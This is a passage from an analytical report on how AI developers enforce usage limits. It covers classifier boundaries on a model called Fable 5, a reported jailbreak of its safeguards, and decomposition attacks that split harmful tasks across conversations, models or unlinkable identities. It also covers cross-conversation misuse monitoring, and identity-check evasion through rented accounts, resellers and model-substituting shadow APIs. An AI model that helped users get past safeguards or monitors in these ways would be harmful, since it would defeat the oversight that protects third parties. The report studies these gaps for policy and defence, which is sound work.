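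A developer can shrink the margin later by drawing the boundary more precisely. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier blocks, asked outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, the 7 August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. People with questions about lab results or symptoms could now mostly use Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research. That is a weaker assurance than a measured rate of misses, and outsiders can't tell from it how much the update reduced safety, if at all.

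Changes like this also make test results go out of date. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that any score for Fable 5 with its classifiers on may not hold, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. The Batch was writing about the model's usefulness, but the same is true of its safety.

Anthropic also tried enforcing one restriction without telling users. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and disclosed it in a paragraph of a 319-page document. Researchers protested within hours, and Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible. Hiding a block may make it harder for rule-breakers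 to adapt, but users whom the classifier has misjudged can't complain about a block they don't know about, and complaints are one way a developer finds out where its boundary is wrong.

### The Amazon report

Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government responded with export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone until 1 July.

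Anthropic tested weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any of the hacking abilities that set Fable 5's underlying model apart, and called the result a borderline case involving routine defensive work.

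Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders agreed. The open letter said that other commercial and open models could reproduce the reported results. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, signed the letter and had read the paper, which most of the other signatories had not. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems. The researchers got their results by making requests that defenders make every day, then taking several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test repairs. She doesn't think this counts as getting past a safeguard.

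Anthropic's own diagram puts finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests, which the classifiers are supposed to block, rather than in the margin of probably harmless ones. The classifiers therefore missed something they were meant to catch. Anthropic's case for calling the miss minor depends mainly on the comparison with weaker models. That comparison is a good reason to think this bypass put nobody in greater danger, but it would be a weak defense of a bypass that gave users something they couldn't get elsewhere.

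Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to separate these cases. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone else could obtain it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Such a scale would give a government grounds to react to some jailbreaks and ignore others, which it didn't have in June.

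Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is the company's own figure and covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards would resist a different approach to the same result. The safeguards in general have some outside support. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Amy Herzog, security chief of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers helped improve the new protections.

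The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the reported behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. She was wrong that a fix was impossible, at least for the technique in the report, but right that it would make the model worse for defence. After the model returned, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders", but Herzog says the guardrails' most important job is to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research. Defenders want to do the same research, and a classifier that only reads requests can't allow it for them while blocking it for adversaries.

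### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Better classifiers would reduce these mistakes, but they can't eliminate them. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, worked out why in theory. They describe a filter as a function that passes a text unchanged if it belongs to a set *P* of permitted texts and otherwise replaces it with something harmless, such as a refusal:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \in P \\ x' & \text{otherwise, with } x' \in P \end{cases}$$

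It is hard to decide what belongs in *P* when the rule concerns meaning. Models write programs, and a provider may want to block programs that behave maliciously. Under Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, no general procedure can take any program and always decide whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can always tell a malicious program from an innocent one. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They still take it as a reason to expect difficulty, and they point to virus detection, where people have struggled with the same problem for decades. People still find antivirus software worth running, so a filter can be useful even if it isn't always right.

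Glukhov and colleagues argue that a user can split a harmful task into parts that are harmless individually, and that a filter checking each part in a separate conversation can't detect the whole. Tightening the filter doesn't help much, because a useful model has to be able to produce such ordinary parts. The idea is older than AI models. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov wrote about several robots that each perform an innocent act and together poison someone.

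A user who tries to get forbidden help by asking for permitted parts has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a model will print every letter of the alphabet, but only someone who already knows a forbidden text could assemble it from letters. Restrictions are therefore probably harder to enforce against experts, who mainly want to save time, than against novices, who don't know what to ask.

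A user can also spread the parts of a task over several models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested pairs made up of a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that mostly doesn't. The strong model did the difficult but harmless work, and the weak one did the easy but harmful work. One set of 300 tasks asked for working programs with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus alone completed none of them because it refused, and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, completed at most 3.3%. Together they completed 42.7%.

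That was the largest gain. Mixtral, another open-weight model, went from succeeding in about 25% of the tasks alone to 31% with Opus's help. The tasks were synthetic, GPT-4 judged the results, and all the models are now old, so the percentages aren't a guide to current risk. The more lasting finding is that the strong model's safeguards never failed. Its provider could have read every request and found only ordinary programming, because the harmful step happened in a model it didn't run.

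### Businesses that build on a model

A provider is further from the final use when a business builds a product on its model. It receives the product's requests but may learn little about how the business uses the answers. For example, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review personal medical advice, but that review happens after the model has answered, and nothing in the request shows whether it took place.

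Some breaches are much easier to spot because the product's label shows its intended use. OpenAI lets people build customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and share them in its GPT Store. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found that a search for "girlfriend" returned multiple chatbots with that label, although OpenAI's policy banned GPTs meant for romantic companionship. The paper also criticises the policy's ban on "regulated activities" as vague, which would make it hard to enforce even if a reviewer looked at every chatbot.

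*Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) examined a simpler rule, OpenAI's requirement that GPTs using outside services link to a privacy policy. Of the 109 outside domains in the study, 92 had a working link. A short script could check for this, yet about one in six domains failed. One link was still a placeholder address. According to the paper, OpenAI did not review the linked pages.

Neither finding gives the share of custom chatbots that serve a forbidden purpose, which a scoped safety claim would need. The girlfriend bots are only examples, and a missing privacy policy is a minor breach compared with, say, unlicensed medical advice. But the findings do suggest that providers miss some breaches because they don't look for them, which is easier to fix than the dual-use problem.

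Similarly, reports of banned accounts don't show how much misuse goes unnoticed. This is true of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which says that users who repeatedly send forbidden requests may get a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban, and of Anthropic's more recent misuse reports. Even a full count of bans wouldn't show it, since the number would rise if misuse grew, if detection improved, or if one offender had several accounts banned.

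Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. Banning a compromised account cuts off an innocent company, and the thief can look for another set of credentials.

### Monitoring over time

A hosting company can overcome much of the difficulty of telling forbidden uses from permitted ones by looking back over an account's history. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who get remote jobs under false identities. They ask a model for cover letters and help with interview questions, as thousands of honest applicants do. No single request reveals the fraud, but a provider that compares many users' histories may notice a pattern. Anthropic's 30-day logs serve the same purpose, and its *Data retention practices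 for Covered Models* names state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as campaigns the logs could reveal.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) measured how much this helps. The study used tasks from hacking contests as stand-ins for real attacks, spread each attack over several conversations, and hid those conversations among 100 times as many harmless ones. A monitor that kept track across conversations caught 85.0% of the attacks, compared with 68.3% for a standard monitor, and caught them sooner, after about 25 harmful steps instead of 37 on the study's measure. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, so some attackers had already received a good deal of help before they were caught.

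The better monitor also refused 4.30% of the harmless conversations, and the standard one would have had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many attacks. With 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, even the lower rate means refusing about 1,170 harmless conversations, or more than four for every harmful one. If only one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, which may be closer to reality for a popular model, the same rate would mean refusing about 430 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A provider could refuse fewer harmless conversations by sending flagged ones to a reviewer instead, but it would then catch attacks later. The paper concludes that such monitoring "helps to catch but does not solve" the problem.

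This also depends on connecting the right conversations. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) observes that earlier successes came from monitors that had access to the linked history. It studies attackers whose requests arrive under identities the provider can't connect. To the monitor, one such attacker looks like several unrelated customers making unremarkable requests.

### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

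Banks, hospitals and law firms often buy access under zero data retention, which means that the provider keeps no history of their prompts and answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it refused to offer the model on those terms, including through cloud platforms, where the stored data may stay with the cloud company. Many customers objected, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company reversed the policy in less than three months.

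Its replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September for release in stages from the autumn. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities. The alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no one at Anthropic has to review them.

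This should work well against a thief or a dishonest employee, whom the customer has good reason to stop, but it works badly if the customer itself is breaking the rules, because the alert then goes to the offender. That may be a small risk for attacks on power grids, since the announcement names large banks and payment companies among the customers who helped to design the system. It is a bigger risk for less obvious breaches, such as skipping the human review of medical advice, which a company might not regard as misuse and which the scans don't seem designed to find.

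In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successors with no data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to Fable 5.2 from November 2026, limits this temporary arrangement to customers' own internal business applications, apart from some products whose makers have agreed terms with Anthropic. The real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse. But in September the company said that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data "is not sufficient" against the most sophisticated misuse. By that standard, the safeguards on these customers' use are incomplete until the new system reaches them, and a safety claim that relies on 30 days of logs doesn't cover that use.

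In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which CX Today describes as a way to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. A misuse campaign that unfolds over several weeks would be hard for it to detect, because recognising the pattern requires some record of earlier activity.

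## Whether a provider can tell who is using the model

US export controls that took effect on 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched three days earlier, from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

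Nationality is hard to check because ordinary use of a model doesn't reveal it. An internet connection gives a rough location and a payment card gives an issuing bank, but a French engineer may live and bank in California. When a business builds Claude into its software, Anthropic deals with the business and usually knows little about the software's users. Asking for passports would have settled some cases, but the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had begun asking some users for identity documents only two months earlier.

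The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, before lifting the controls for everyone. A provider can check an organisation against a list far more easily than it can check the nationality of everyone who works there.

A provider that can't identify the members of a group can be sure of excluding them only by cutting off everyone, which has serious drawbacks. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that when access can vanish overnight, foreign governments and businesses learn to treat American AI as a risk and look for alternatives, the most readily available being open models from China. It cites the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the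 June suspension, and Chinese models are also cheap, so the figures don't show how much of the shift came from fear of being cut off.

### The checks on China

Anthropic had far longer to work on excluding China, so its efforts are a fairer test of identity checks. According to Qian, the basic layer requires a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. These checks stop somebody who has only a Chinese phone and a Chinese bank card, but they don't show who holds the phone or the card. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in use of Claude per person in April 2026, and she suspects that some of those users were really in China. This is weak evidence, because Singapore is also a rich city full of technology firms.

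On 5 September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. Before that, a Chinese firm's subsidiary abroad could buy Claude legitimately.

To apply the new ownership rule, Anthropic has to know who owns a customer and who owns that owner, which it can't learn from anything the customer sends to the model. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, ran into the same problem when it studied companies that sell spyware, whose ultimate owners were hard to trace because investment crossed borders. It argues that restrictions on named companies and countries stay fixed while corporate structures keep changing, so governments should make policy for the whole market, including subsidiaries and resellers. The ownership rule probably works better against large firms, whose lawyers read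 the terms and whose foreign subsidiaries are a matter of public record, than against small, newly formed companies, which have no such record.

The strictest layer is the photo-ID and selfie check that began in April 2026. Certain uses, or signs of trouble on the account, trigger it. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to use such a check. Unlike a phone number, the check ties an account to a living person with a real document.

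An identity check links a person to an account only at the moment of the check. *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, by the Hong Kong journalist Francis Cheng in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes brokers who pay people in Indonesia, where Anthropic offers Claude, to open accounts and complete the identity checks for customers in China. A 24-year-old woman he calls Victoria earned 16,000 rupiah, about one US dollar, for opening an account and buying a subscription in November 2026. She never learned who would use it. A university student who recruited about 20 others got 20,000 rupiah for each one who finished a job.

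In the cases that succeed, the document is genuine, the face matches it, and the country is one that Anthropic serves. The check works as designed, but Anthropic still misidentifies the user because the person who passes the check isn't the person who will use the account.

The trade in other people's identities is also older than the demand for Claude, and it already had workers, brokers and a going rate when Anthropic introduced its check. Cryptocurrency exchanges have had to verify customers for years, and one broker told Cheng that mostly the same people overseas now do the verification for Claude accounts. In 2019 reporters watched an investor in Beijing pay about US$90 for someone else's identity documents to get into a token sale. By December 2024 recruiters in Indonesia were offering less than US$2 for a verified exchange account.

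Repeating the selfie more often would make a borrowed identity much harder to use. But honest customers would hate it, and it doesn't suit software that sends requests all night with nobody in front of a camera.

Anthropic also blocks users in Russia, where the document check worked as Anthropic intended. UA.News reports in *Russian businesses are spending millions on underground access to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) that many Russian users lost access to Claude in October 2026. The service asked them to verify their identity with a passport, and a Russian passport didn't restore the account. Many of them then went to intermediaries.

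### The resale trade

Most people who use Claude from China don't need an account in their own name because they pay a reseller, whose server forwards their requests to Anthropic as though they came from the reseller's accounts. Chinese developers call this service a transfer station. Customers can use it with their usual programming tools because it works through the API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another.

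Qian describes a supply chain in which hardly anyone does the whole job. Some people supply accounts and the identities behind them, others run the relay and handle payment, and others buy access wholesale and resell it to individuals. The customers include students, professors, programmers and companies. Because the parts are separate, a provider that shuts down one relay leaves the account suppliers and customers available to the next operator.

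Resellers usually charge about one yuan for a dollar's worth of use at Anthropic's rates, or roughly 15 cents on the dollar. Qian puts the usual discount at 70 to 90%. According to an account in Lawfare, prices are this low partly because resellers collect the free credit that new accounts receive and divide one subscription's allowance among several customers. Some also charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one, or sell records of their customers' conversations.

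This market clearly exists. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes sellers who advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan. On 8 November an Indonesian publication counted 28 listings from 16 online sellers offering help with Claude's identity checks. Cheng also interviewed buyers, recruits and a broker, several of them under their own names.

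The size of this gray market is uncertain. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports, citing one occupant, that six of the roughly 30 tenants in an office building in Beijing's Haidian district sell access to American models. DT Next, an Indian news outlet, repeats this and adds that tens of thousands of such businesses reportedly exist across China. It takes the larger figure from The Chosun, a South Korean newspaper that drew on The Information, and doesn't explain how the businesses were counted.

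DT Next received the claim about shell companies the same way. Resellers allegedly set up firms in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business agreements with Anthropic or with Amazon's cloud division. If this is true, it is more serious than the trade in borrowed selfies, because a business contract covers many users at once and a newly formed firm could look independent under the ownership rule. The claim fits what the Atlantic Council found among spyware companies, but no named company or contract supports it.

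Several of the more lurid claims have even less support. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* attributes the 93% discount in its headline to one contributor to an internet forum. Other contributors said resellers pay with stolen cards, but nobody showed how common this is. Much of the coverage, including the IBTimes UK article and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, relies on Qian's research, so its agreement with her adds little evidence.

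The claim that resellers sell customers' conversations now has more support. Qian treated it as unconfirmed in the spring, but in September 2026, according to UA.News, Anthropic reported that resellers were selling users' correspondence without telling them. Anthropic may have good evidence for this, though it also benefits if buyers fear resellers. Some of the conversations may end up as training data for rival models, which is a separate problem from identifying who is sending the requests.

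GPTunneL, a Russian company that sells access to AI models, estimates that Russia's unofficial market is worth 100 to 150 million roubles a month, against about 700 million for legal providers. It says the number of unofficial sellers rose from almost none at the end of 2025 to about 50 by August 2026. GPTunneL competes with these sellers, so it has a reason to exaggerate their number and the threat they pose. Purchasing records are better evidence of demand. Russia's National Payment Card System issued requests to buy access to Claude Max, a subscription plan, and the retail chain Magnit bought licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Large companies don't seem to feel they need to hide such purchases, despite the restriction.

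### What the buyers receive

Some of these customers aren't using the model they think they are. The best evidence comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. The researchers searched the published code of academic papers for unofficial access services, which they call shadow APIs. They found 17, used in 187 papers, mostly by authors at institutions in places such as China where the official services aren't available. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services. Four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

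They then tested three popular services in detail, buying access to eight models from each, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one service). Their main test used a tool called LLMmap, which sends a model chosen prompts and compares the replies with those of known models. The researchers first tried it on endpoints they had built themselves, some serving the model they advertised and some serving a substitute. The tool was right 96% of the time. It wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the advertised model and missed 5% of the substitutes.

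Of the 24 endpoints on sale, 11 failed, which is the 45.83% that the paper reports. Sorting the individual results by what the tool matched gives a more mixed picture:

| Closest match found by Zhang and colleagues | GPT and Gemini endpoints | DeepSeek endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| The model advertised | 9 | 1 |
| The model advertised, but a noticeably looser match | 2 | 1 |
| A different model from the same developer | 4 | 3 |
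| A model from another developer | 3 | 1 |

In the two flagrant cases, endpoints sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 gave answers that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from China. Two other services apparently made a milder swap, selling Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash but supplying the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The 11 failures out of 24 mean that customers were often cheated about which model they got. For OpenAI and Google, the more important result is that 15 of the 18 endpoints sold under their models' names seem to have reached one of their own models, so the restriction on where people may use these models still failed most of the time.

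A model that the test identified as genuine could still perform worse through a reseller. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers, although the test identified it as the genuine model every time. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers reduced the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, to save money. Price had no measurable connection with how far accuracy fell.

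The audit ran from September to December 2025 and didn't include Claude. Zhang and colleagues also decline to extend the results to the 14 services they didn't test. The only evidence about Claude is testimony, such as a Russian technology executive's remark in UA.News that intermediaries may supply cheaper Chinese models in its place.

When a reseller diverts a request to a small open model, the request bypasses Anthropic's safeguards, but the customer doesn't get Claude's abilities. Requests that do reach Claude still pass through its classifiers, but resale makes it harder to monitor users over time. If dozens of strangers share an account, its history doesn't describe any one person, and one person's requests may be spread over several accounts as the reseller replaces those that Anthropic bans.

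### Getting into a vetted programme

Resellers can use ordinary accounts more easily than vetted ones. Developers reserve their least restricted models for vetted customers, whose organisations they know by name. The release of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic thought could enable dangerous cyberattacks, was a test of whether knowing the organisation is enough to tell who is using the model. In April 2026 Anthropic offered it only to a limited group of partners, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco.

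According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the programme, and used it regularly afterwards. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the group guessed where to find the model, using information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group apparently did not use the model for attacks, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they built simple websites with it.

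Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents its reporters saw. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", but did not confirm the access itself. At that stage there was no sign that the intruders had gone beyond the contractor's environment or compromised Anthropic's own systems. The source also said the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. That would be the most important claim if true, but it had no public confirmation.

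David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had access, and he reckoned that this meant thousands of people. Simple arithmetic supports him. If 2,000 people can reach a model and each has a one in 1,000 chance over a year of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

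Those numbers are invented, and people's lapses aren't independent, but the chance remains uncomfortably high under much more favorable assumptions. With 200 people instead of 2,000, it is about 18%. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model if some random forum had, but he gave no evidence for this.

Vetting in this case seems to have confirmed that the partners were who they claimed to be, but it did not control who could act under the name of an approved organisation or a contractor. OpenAI's programmes for security workers face the same risk, which grows with each customer they admit. The company can reduce it by requiring individual logins and approved devices and by monitoring for unusual use, none of which depends on the model.

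### Age limits

Consumer chatbots commonly set a minimum age, which can be harder to check than nationality. An adult customer can show a passport as evidence of nationality, but many children have no identity document to hand. A provider that doesn't want to ask every adult for identification has to estimate age from a face or from the way someone writes and behaves.

Age estimates can mistake adults for minors and minors for adults. Because adults outnumber children on most services, most of the errors affect adults. On a hypothetical service with 10 million users, 5% of them under 18, a test that misjudges one person in ten regardless of age would correctly flag 450,000 of the 500,000 minors and miss 50,000. It would also flag 950,000 adults as minors, so about two thirds of the people flagged would be adults.

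The service can move the threshold, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. If it flags only people who look or sound very young, fewer adults complain and more sixteen-year-olds get through. Letting flagged adults appeal by showing an ID fixes most of those mistakes, but the service then has to collect a great many identity documents. A child who uses a parent's logged-in account gets past all of this because the check applies to whoever opened the account. The Indonesian accounts work for much the same reason.

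An error in an age check need not do much harm, though, if the provider plans for it. The provider can give flagged users a version of the model that is more careful about sex, self-harm and similar subjects, instead of cutting them off. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor then gets some irritating answers, whereas the Americans who lost Fable 5 in June could not use it at all. This makes an age limit easier to tolerate than a nationality limit, even when the age check is no more accurate.

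### What the checks cost the people who evade them

Defenders of identity checks usually argue that the checks don't have to be perfect, because they turn away most people and make access harder for the rest. Cheng's reporting gives this some support. Xiaopai Liu, who runs an image-generation company, estimates that he has lost nearly 20 Claude accounts to bans. Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher, paid a reseller about US$190 after Anthropic banned two of his accounts, but he never gained access and was still waiting for his refund. One seller of identity checks warned customers that Anthropic might ban an account straight after it passed, and that they would get no refund. Liu has added three accounts for Google's Gemini and says he may spend the money there if he loses another Claude account.

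So the checks do cost people money and time. The trouble is that a relay can spread the cost. Suppose a verified identity costs a reseller *V* dollars, the account lasts *L* months before Anthropic bans it, and *n* customers share it. The check then adds this much to each customer's monthly bill:

$$\frac{V}{nL}$$

One shop that Cheng found charged US$20 for verification. Someone who wants a private account for a month pays the full $20. If 24 people share the account for that month, verification costs each of them about 83 cents. If Anthropic bans the shared account after a week, the cost per person rises to a little over three dollars per month of use, and the reseller also loses the rest of the subscription.

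A harder identity test raises *V*, faster bans reduce *L*, and noticing that one account has two dozen users reduces *n*. The last two are probably more worthwhile, since brokers can find people willing to take a verification selfie for a dollar or two. Both depend on what a provider sees after the identity check. Cheng found no data on how long rented accounts usually last. Without it, nobody outside the companies can tell whether bans seriously hurt the resellers or are an ordinary business expense, although the steep discounts suggest the second.

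It is even harder to estimate how many people the checks turn away. Resellers and their customers leave traces in shops, forums and news stories, but a student in Shanghai who failed to register and switched to a Chinese model leaves none. Many more people could well have given up than found a way around the checks. If so, and if Anthropic's aim is to keep most Chinese firms from building their business on Claude, the restrictions would be a success, partly because of the ownership rule.

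This is much less reassuring if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability from a few people who badly want it. They will pay, try again after a ban and put up with a dishonest reseller. They do have more reason to be cautious than an ordinary programmer, because a reseller can read everything that passes through its server. UA.News reports that requests sometimes go through three or four intermediaries, so anyone planning a serious crime could be describing it to several strangers, some of whom may sell the transcript. A foreign intelligence service could avoid that risk by recruiting its own account holders or setting up its own company.

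## Enforcing a developer's terms through clouds and other platforms

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. They bill the customer, but Anthropic wrote the usage policy. Most buyers are presumably ordinary businesses that already keep their data with a cloud company. A company that hides its owners can also buy Claude this way, and resellers have allegedly used shell companies to buy it from Amazon.

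A firm whose app used Claude to answer patients' questions about their medicines would have to meet Anthropic's conditions for personal medical advice, including review by a qualified person. The firm could buy Claude from any of the three clouds under nearly the same rules, but who held its prompts and who looked for breaches would depend on the cloud.

### Whose rules the customer accepts

Anthropic itself sells Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and anyone who uses Claude there agrees to a contract with Anthropic. But AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models itself and adds Alibaba's licence as an extra condition. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* collects the licences for models on the service.

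The August 2025 version of Anthropic's contract for Bedrock includes the usage policy and the list of supported regions. It forbids resale without Anthropic's approval and makes the firm responsible for everything that happens under its account. The firm must also answer reasonable requests for information, including about who it is and what it uses Claude for. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules. If a patient sued Anthropic because the firm had ignored the usage policy, the firm would have to defend the case and pay any judgment.

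The other two clouds have similar arrangements. Google Cloud applies Anthropic's commercial terms to Claude unless the customer has a separate agreement with Anthropic. Microsoft says that Foundry customers agree to Anthropic's terms and that Anthropic is the data processor, meaning it handles prompts and answers on the customer's behalf.

So the firm is bound by the usage policy whichever cloud it chooses. Anthropic's terms also require the firm's users to comply, but the patient has no contract with Anthropic and has probably never heard of the policy. Anthropic can act against the firm, but it has to rely on the firm to act against the patient.

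The firm must also follow the cloud's own rules. Under its general service terms, AWS notifies a customer of prohibited content and may remove the content or suspend the service if the customer hasn't acted within two business days. That procedure suits illegal files on a website but does little about a harmful answer that a model has already given. In a post for public-sector customers, AWS also says that Bedrock's automatic safety mechanisms can't tell malicious intent from a legitimate need, such as a police analyst's need to read threats.

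### Who keeps the prompts and who reads them

AWS runs its own copy of Claude. It copies the developer's software into accounts that only the Bedrock team operates. AWS says model developers can't enter those accounts, so they have no access to logs, prompts or answers.

For most Claude models, AWS doesn't keep the prompts either. AWS's *Data retention* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.8, for which AWS stores nothing, whatever settings the customer chooses. If the medicines app ran on Opus 4.8, only the firm could look back over a month of its conversations. As an exception, AWS may block and store images that seem to show child sexual abuse, and may report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States.

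Google's ordinary monitoring starts with an automatic classifier. If the classifier detects suspicious activity, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read the flagged ones and ask the customer to explain. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default, and others can apply for an exemption. Large customers are presumably more likely to have master agreements, so Google may monitor some of its heaviest users less closely.

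It isn't clear whether this ordinary logging covers Claude. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes it as logging "for Google models", but the main description of abuse monitoring says that Google's systems also check compliance with Anthropic's terms.

Foundry works differently because Anthropic runs the service. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, the model runs either on Microsoft's Azure cloud or on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Even on Azure, Anthropic can review content its safety systems flag. It also receives classifier scores, account identifiers and billing data, and stores them on its own systems. Microsoft passes on the customer's contact details and usage volume. Anthropic therefore knows roughly as much about a Foundry customer as about one who buys from it directly, unless the customer has zero data retention,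 which Microsoft offers for highly sensitive work.

Microsoft doesn't treat every developer this way. For models that it hosts itself on Foundry, Microsoft is the data processor. Amazon sells Claude both through Bedrock and through a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles retained data just as it does for direct customers. An outsider who knows only that a customer gets Claude through Amazon therefore can't tell who is monitoring for misuse.

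The table shows the position of a firm that buys Claude through each cloud. Fable 5 has its own rows because the clouds treat it differently.

| Question | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose terms bind the firm? | Anthropic's and AWS's | Anthropic's and Google's | Anthropic's and Microsoft's |
| How does the usage policy reach the firm's users? | Through the firm | Through the firm; resellers of the strongest models must also pass on Google's monitoring terms | Through the firm |
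| Who runs the model? | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Who stores prompts to ordinary Claude models? | Nobody, apart from suspected child abuse images | Google may keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days; unclear whether this covers Claude | Anthropic keeps flagged content; period not stated for Foundry |
| Who stores prompts to Fable 5? | AWS, for up to 30 days | Google, for up to 30 days | Anthropic, for 30 days |
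| Who looks for abuse of Fable 5? | AWS | Google, perhaps with Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What does Anthropic learn? | No prompts or answers; not stated whether AWS names offenders | Google requires sharing with Anthropic; not stated exactly what Anthropic receives | Flagged content, scores, identifiers, billing data and contact details |
| Who can suspend the firm? | AWS; Anthropic by contract, but not stated how it would single out one customer | Google; not stated how Anthropic would do it | Not stated; probably Anthropic, which runs the model, or Microsoft, which runs the endpoint |

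The table leaves out eligible customers with a temporary exemption from storage. The most important gaps are in the last two rows. Anthropic has a contractual right to suspend a Bedrock customer that breaks its policy, but AWS holds the evidence and doesn't say in its public documentation whether it would share even the customer's name. Private agreements between the companies may well settle this.

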